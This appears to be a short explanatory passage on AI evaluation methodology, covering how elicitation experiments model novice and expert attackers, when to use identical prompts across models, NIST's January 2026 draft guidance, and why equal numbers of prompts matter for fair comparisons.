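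Both questions matter when the attacker is unskilled. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to model attackers with different levels of expertise and resources. A novice's prompts may contain cues that lower the quality of the model's help, so a test with expert prompts could overstate the help the novice would get. But a novice can copy an expert's prompt from the internet, and a score that was low because of clumsy wording would then understate that help.

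Evaluators comparing models must also decide whether to use the same prompt for each. The International Network says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance and asked for comments on how evaluators should carry out and report such tests. When each model has its own prompt, a fair comparison also requires trying the same number of prompts for each, because trying ten for one model and one for the other can produce a seven-point lead between equally capable models.
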